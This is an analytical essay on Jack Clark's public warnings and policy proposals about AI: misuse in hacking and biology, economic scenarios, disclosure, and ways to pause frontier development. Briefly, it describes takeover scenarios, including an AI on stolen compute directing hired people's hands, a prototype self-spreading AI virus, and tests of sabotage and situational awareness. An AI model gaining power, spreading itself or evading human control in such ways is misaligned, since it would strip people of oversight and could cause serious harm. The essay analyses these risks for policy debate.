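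Clark has also said little about how such a disaster would unfold. In *Import AI 410*, he described people who go into AI policy because they literally believe that AI could end the world, either by gradually taking all power from humans or by killing them. In issue 480, he sketched a more specific scenario in which an AI system running on stolen computing power might pay people to wear sensor gloves, so that it could direct their hands and learn from their movements. He wrote that he was not endorsing this future. The scenario is a thought experiment with no evidence behind it, but it answers a common doubt about how a program without a body could get things done.

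In June, Clark said he was "worried for my kids" if society did not have a serious conversation about where AI was heading, according to The News International's *Anthropic's Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (2026).

### Misuse in cybersecurity and biology

AI can be misused even if it has no goals of its own, because a model only has to do what its user asks. In 2018 Clark and his co-authors argued that AI would make attacks cheaper. At the IMF he said that the good and bad effects of a general ability are "bound up, inseparably". As models got better at writing software, they also got better at finding its weaknesses, which helps both defenders who want to fix them and attackers who want to exploit them. He expects the same in biology, where AI that can do science can also help people misuse it.

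In *Import AI 467*, for example, Clark reported that researchers from the University of Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere had built a prototype computer virus that used AI to work out how to spread, and ran the AI on the machines it infected. The virus relied on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company could have stopped it by closing an account. Clark wrote in his headline that such viruses "are here", which is a bit strong for a laboratory prototype.

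Commercial pressure makes restrictions harder to maintain. In issue 476, Clark noted that the French company Mistral was promoting a new model partly by saying that it is good at cybersecurity and will do work that models from Anthropic and OpenAI refuse. Mistral planned to release it as an open-weight model. Defenders have a legitimate use for it, because refusals hinder their work too, but attackers will also find it useful.

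In October 2025, Clark reported on a test of the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. Researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations used AI to design altered versions of dangerous proteins, and the software did not reliably recognise them. Updates improved detection, but no product caught every altered protein. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. Clark concluded that somebody would probably have to build the biggest AI model in the world and use it to check all orders. This assumes that the defenders always have the better model, and it would benefit companies that build very big models.

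Clark predicted at Oxford that by November 2026 AI would be good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" to scientific progress and potentially to the spread of bioweapon risks. The prediction about science has decent support. In a test he covered in issue 475, the best model completed 45.3 percent of 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory, in fields including chemistry and biology. The prediction about weapons is very hard to prove wrong because he said only that AI would "potentially" be relevant. He cited no case of anyone using AI to make a biological weapon.

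"Inseparably" is probably too strong. General skill at biology or programming helps both good and bad users, but a company can restrict dangerous uses or watch some fields more closely. Clark told the IMF that biological research needed the strictest human oversight. He also welcomed, as one measure among several, Google DeepMind's attempt to put hidden marks in AI-designed proteins so that others can recognise them. These marks only help if the designer uses a tool that adds them.

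The risks of misuse and loss of control overlap in laboratories that run without people. Clark discussed a start-up that wants to let AI systems order their own biological experiments, and warned that a skilled artificial biologist working around the clock with no human input could cause "great peril as well as great abundance".

### The $44 trillion economy

In 2025 Clark told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected economic growth of 3 to 5 percent a year with AI. In October 2026 he told the IMF's audience that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. The figure comes from a model built by economists at the Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. It is the most extreme of three scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which gives these results at 2025 prices:

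| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 | Compared with no AI | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% | 45.2% |

If GDP is about $31 trillion in 2026, growth of 3 to 5 percent a year would bring it to roughly $35 trillion to $38 trillion in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Reaching $44.4 trillion would take average growth of more than 9 percent a year.

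The $44 trillion is a scenario, not a forecast, so it doesn't mean that Clark's forecast has tripled. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the technical report on the model, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) write that the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. Clark did introduce the number with "if you assume", but he left out the two lower scenarios and said the number followed from the technology continuing to get better.

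The extreme scenario assumes that AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks, does nearly all of them on its own and creates essentially no new ones for people, and that companies adopt it quickly. By 2030, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, and GDP is growing by 15 percent a year. Anthropic says this would probably require recursive self-improvement. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment, though more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

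Clark also argued that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions, and that AI scientists would supply them. He may be right about AI and science, but the $44 trillion figure isn't evidence for it, because nearly all the growth in the model comes from automating existing work. Korinek and colleagues found that faster discovery raised labour productivity by well under 1 percent in all three scenarios, because physical tasks still held research back. They consider this a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

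Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) also pointed out that the model calculates what the economy could produce, but not whether anyone could afford to buy it. If many people lose their income, they spend less, and other people lose their jobs as a result. The model also leaves out financial disruption and catastrophic risks, so the number does not cover Clark's two other fears. Financial disruption is a serious possibility even if AI disappoints. In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Clark debated with Michael Burry, an investor who foresaw the 2008 mortgage crisis and is sceptical about the trillions of dollars going into AI infrastructure.

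### Firms with many computers and few workers

In the extreme scenario, the distribution of income is more worrying than the total amount. Without AI, the model implies a GDP of about $33.5 trillion in 2030, of which workers would receive roughly 60 percent, or $20 trillion. In the extreme scenario they receive 45.2 percent of $44.4 trillion, which is also $20 trillion, so nearly all of the almost $11 trillion gain goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, because it is hard for, say, a software engineer to become an electrician.

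Clark expects the economy to become what he calls "capital-heavy, human-light". As AI improves, a company gains more from spending its next dollar on AI than on staff, so new companies will own or rent a lot of computing power and employ few people. He thinks AI-run companies will eventually trade with one another, forming a "machine economy" inside the human one. At Oxford he also predicted that very small groups of people would be able to do what now takes an organisation of more than 10,000.

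His own institute's model assumes no rapid progress in robotics, so office workers who lose their jobs can move into manual trades. Clark is gloomier, and expects robots in those trades too by 2028.

Clark's evidence on jobs comes mostly from Anthropic, where some staff now manage and check Claude's work instead of writing code. He said that the company, with about 4,000 people, felt more like one of 40,000. He now expects to hire different numbers of people in some teams. Young people who grew up with AI are in demand, and so are very experienced people who can think of ambitious projects. But Anthropic mostly produces software and makes the tool its staff are using, so the effects on other employers may be much smaller or come later.

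National statistics don't settle the matter. Anton Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, which fits either a modest future or the very beginning of an extreme one. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI was improving and spreading. In the model, almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

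### Whether the warnings serve Anthropic

Alarming claims about AI also make it sound powerful, and Clark's company, Anthropic, sells it. After the speech at The Curve, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening people to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Simon Willison's suspicion of companies raising money also applies here, although he trusts Clark more than most.

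As one of Anthropic's seven founders, Clark has a lot at stake financially. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (August 2026) reported that the company was said to be close to a stock-market listing at $2 trillion, which would make each 1 percent of it worth $20 billion.

The objection is most convincing for his economic claims. An investor would have to expect something like the extreme scenario to believe in a $30 trillion market, which would be about as large as the US economy. The institute published its scenarios two weeks after Fortune's report, and in October Clark gave an audience of bankers and policymakers only the highest number. There is no evidence that he left out the other two to help the listing, but he should have mentioned them.

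Sacks's criticism is less convincing for Clark's warnings about extinction, which are an odd way to sell a product and might lead to rules that Anthropic would dislike. In the speech, Clark urged the public to "force" companies like his to share economic data, monitor for harm to users and publish details about misaligned systems. This is a reasonable but incomplete reply to Sacks, because a large company can meet such duties more easily than a start-up.

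Clark acknowledged the conflict of interest when he published the IMF lecture. He described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen, and said he was trying to be clear about "my own culpability". The tests he cites of sabotage, DNA screening and self-spreading viruses all came from outside Anthropic. The growth scenarios, the report of rising situational awareness and the stories about a transformed workplace came from Anthropic itself, so they deserve more doubt until others have checked them.

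## What he wants done: measurement, disclosure and a way to slow down

Clark's oldest policy idea, that governments should measure AI themselves, would make claims like these easier to check. He thinks governments can't act on what they don't know about. He and his colleagues at OpenAI asked for this measurement in 2019, when they withheld GPT-2, and much of what he has proposed since depends on it.

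Clark has done some of the measuring himself. He co-wrote the 2021 annual report of the AI Index, a Stanford University project that collects statistics on AI. The report showed, for example, that 31.7 percent of the AI papers posted on the main preprint server in 2020 dealt with computer vision. Later that year, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that such indexes were not enough, because universities and think tanks usually lack a government's access to data and some of their projects don't last.

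### What governments would measure

Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark wanted governments to collect information about AI and to keep collecting it. One of their main examples was facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies did not work equally well for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred such systems and found significant gaps between demographic groups. But companies update their software all the time, so an audit soon goes out of date. Whittlestone and Clark proposed continuous testing, and similar tracking of research and of what goes into it:

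| What a government would track | How | What it could do with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in facial recognition products | Run each product on standard sets of photographs | Check that it obeys the law, publish rankings |
| Research on AI for hacking | Follow published papers and code | Pay for more work on defence |
| Computing power used in training | Estimate it from papers and spending | Learn early who may build very capable systems |
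| Use of AI in particular jobs | Count deployments by sector | Prepare for changes in work |

Governments would set the goals and keep the data, but could hire universities or companies for some of the work. Whittlestone and Clark feared that industry would otherwise "mark their own work". They suggested starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a department's existing need, because a measurement office could easily produce numbers that no policymaker used.

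The uses they listed did not include stopping a company from training a model. In a footnote, they also wrote that governments would study what an ordinary customer could see and would not seek "privileged access" to companies' internal property. That access now looks essential. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release, a decision that Clark discussed with Reason, a libertarian magazine, in June 2026. A government with only a customer's view would have missed that model, as well as the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which also came from inside the company.

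Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would increasingly know things that governments didn't, surprises would push officials into hurried laws, and private money would pay for measurement that served narrow commercial interests. Clark now runs a measurement institute that belongs to Anthropic. The company says the institute's goal is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning as it builds frontier AI, and some of what the institute has published doesn't promote the company. But Anthropic still decides what to measure and what to publish, which is close to the arrangement Clark warned about.

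### Private regulators that compete

Somebody also has to make companies act on the results of measurement, because measuring a danger doesn't reduce it. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, proposed that private firms do this under government supervision. They noted that industry had more money and talent than government. Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. They wanted to give engineers a reason to work on regulation too.

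In their scheme, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which can each use a different method. Every car company must hire one of them but can switch. One regulator might use machine learning to search the cars' driving data for risky behaviour, and require changes when it finds any. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because a regulator that fails to deliver the required outcome can lose its licence. The government has to oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

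Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that a private regulator may go easy on the companies it oversees to keep their business, since they pay it, as companies paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They also admitted that a market of competing regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a particular type of AI, which is close to the situation with frontier models. A regulator with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left.

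The scheme also depends on countable outcomes. A government can count car crashes and tighten the limit the next year, but with loss of control even one case might be too many, and revoking a licence afterwards would be pointless. Regulatory markets therefore suit cars, banks and drones much better than the danger Clark now stresses most. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, makes a good case for a different benefit, which is that people who work close to an industry may notice problems that politicians overlook. Clark was still discussing market-based regulation in the interview with Reason.

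### Policies that nobody would regret

In *Import AI 405*, published in March 2025, Clark (2025) sorted policies by whether they would still look sensible if AI progressed slowly. He had been pushing for outside organisations to test AI, for governments to monitor its economic effects, for more chip factories and power stations, and for better security at AI companies. He called these "no regret" actions because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. He said they would "almost certainly not" be enough if it arrived by 2027.

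Clark considered three stronger measures without endorsing any of them: security so strict that it would make employees miserable, compulsory third-party testing before a model's release, and loud public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. If powerful AI turned out to be far off, the first two would have slowed progress and provoked a backlash, and the third would have made those giving the warnings look foolish. Clark thought the fight over SB 1047, a proposed AI law in California, had been a preview of the backlash.

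Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, was scathing about this. He contrasted Clark's worries about annoying tests and slower progress with Amodei's view that there was a substantial chance of everyone dying. He argued that the race to build AI would stop if policymakers understood the dangers that many Anthropic employees believed in, and that Anthropic was instead arguing against regulation.

Clark was wondering aloud whether to support more regulation than before, so Samin's account of what he wrote isn't quite right. But Samin had a point. Clark treated the early arrival of powerful AI as a "what if" in the same month that he told Politico to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. If he believed his own forecast, he already had a reason to support stronger measures. He also never compared the size of the possible regrets. If compulsory testing would do ten times as much good if powerful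 AI came soon as it would do harm if it came late, the testing would be worth having whenever the chance of "soon" was above one in eleven.

A few weeks later, in the essay "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", Clark looked at the same problem from a policymaker's side. ("Eschatological" means concerned with the end of the world.) He imagined an earnest young person with a PhD telling a senior official that something like a god is coming in two years, when the official is already worried about a war in Europe, rising prices and seventeen groups planning attacks.

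Every response would have drawbacks for the official. Export controls on chips anger a huge industry and add to international tensions. A new institute to study AI takes scarce staff from other work. Voluntary commitments require bargaining with companies that have more people on the job and much better information. Passing new laws uses up political favours, and companies will fight the laws or try to bend them. Even if the official does all of this and it works, the reward is that a disaster few people believed in doesn't happen. The young person then thanks the official and says that those were the minimum steps and the hard work can now start.

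Clark knew this bargaining as a company representative, because he was running Anthropic's public policy at the time. His essay explains well why policy lags behind the warnings. It is less useful to the official, because he wished everyone luck without saying which of the four moves best justified its downsides.

### Making companies disclose

At The Curve in October 2025, Clark told the public to "force" companies to share data, including details of misaligned systems, which outsiders often have no other way to get. He was sure that some crisis would come, and thought it would give policymakers cover for much more ambitious measures. He wanted companies to be disclosing information before then. He had already worried about surprises and hurried laws in 2021, but his remedy now called for information from inside the companies, beyond what a customer could see. He also wanted labour groups,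 religious leaders and others outside the industry to say what made them anxious, so that their concerns would decide what companies had to reveal.

He did not say which agency would enforce this or what would happen to a company that refused. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, is more concrete. The minimum it proposes is mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, plus legal protection for whistleblowers. It also warns that benchmarks often fail to capture the capabilities that matter, which is a problem for anyone who relies on measurement as much as Clark does.

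The United States has not gone far in this direction. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI that left government safety testing voluntary. Anthropic welcomed the order, according to *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*, a BBC News report by Islam and Hays.

### A brake pedal

The same week, Clark told the BBC's Newsnight programme that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no "brake pedal". He thought the world would eventually need new regulations, and compared AI to the oil boom of a century ago. He said sensible rules had given people confidence in oil, so they no longer had to worry about the personalities of the men who ran the oil companies. He was arguing that governments could control AI companies, whose power he had used oil to illustrate in 2023. Islam and Hays noted that he did not explain how the brake would work.

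In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, he and Marina Favaro said they wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of frontier models, so that society and alignment research could catch up. They did not ask anyone to stop immediately, although The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* reported this as a call for a "global freeze". They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it.

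They set this condition because they saw a collective action problem, a phrase Clark and Hadfield had used in 2020 about slowing AI down. Even if every leading laboratory would rather slow down together than race, each could gain by carrying on in secret while the others stopped. Each knows that the others could do the same, so they all keep racing. One way out is to make cheating visible, since a laboratory that cheated would gain little if its rivals noticed within weeks and started up again. Slowing down therefore also requires measurement that can show whether a datacenter somewhere in the world is training a frontier model.

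Favaro and Clark admitted that this would be very hard. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and its inputs have many ordinary uses. They pointed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between Washington and Moscow as proof that countries can verify such agreements, but added that verification regimes took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down.

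Time is the biggest problem. *The Closing Window* argues that before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research, governments need to know when to restrain AI. Clark has said since October that such systems are more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. If both are right, the world has about a year to do work that used to take decades.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) instead disputes the premise that recursive self-improvement would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI system. Favaro and Clark claimed only that self-improvement might raise the risk of losing control, so their argument doesn't need a premise that strong. The criticism would be stronger against an immediate pause, which has drawbacks even if the danger never comes, than against having the means to pause.

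That summer about 1,300 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of several companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. Clark called such statements "an essential prerequisite" for dealing with the problem. He went a little further than he had in June, writing that some levels of intelligence might be too dangerous to pursue for now. In October, when he published his IMF lecture, Clark wrote that humanity could share in AI's benefits if it exercised "proper foresight and restraint".

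Clark has moved from wanting governments to watch AI to wanting companies and governments to be able to slow or pause it. Favaro and Clark wrote that laboratories in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. They also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they left all three open. The missing trigger is the most surprising gap, because Clark has been plotting AI's test scores for more than a decade and could name a score that would make him want to stop.

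### Building what he warns about

Anthropic could slow its own work without a treaty. The newsletter *The AI Daily Brief* reported that critics of *Pacing the Frontier* accused the industry of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Samin had made a similar complaint in 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic's founders had built the company on the idea of not fuelling a race. As of June 2026, none of the major companies had said it would pause its own research.

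Clark answers by pointing to competition. He and Favaro wrote that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it mostly changes who is in front. If it let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone might be less safe. The argument is reasonable, but every company in the race can make it, and it holds only for a company that really is more careful than its rivals.

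On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a limited delay at Anthropic alone. The company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay.

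If the estimate is roughly accurate, Clark is right that one company can't slow the field much by itself. But the estimate measures only the time gained, not any improvement in security and alignment, which was the purpose Amodei gave. The gain could also be larger if other companies followed. Anthropic's willingness to give up at least six weeks suggests that competition leaves a leading company more room to slow down than Clark's answer implies.

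Competition is a much weaker excuse when rules apply to everyone. A law requiring all American labs to undergo outside testing would also burden Anthropic's domestic rivals, and it would need no treaty. Chinese developers would escape it, which is a real drawback. Still, Anthropic's welcome for an order that kept testing voluntary is harder to reconcile with Clark's warnings than its refusal to stop alone is.
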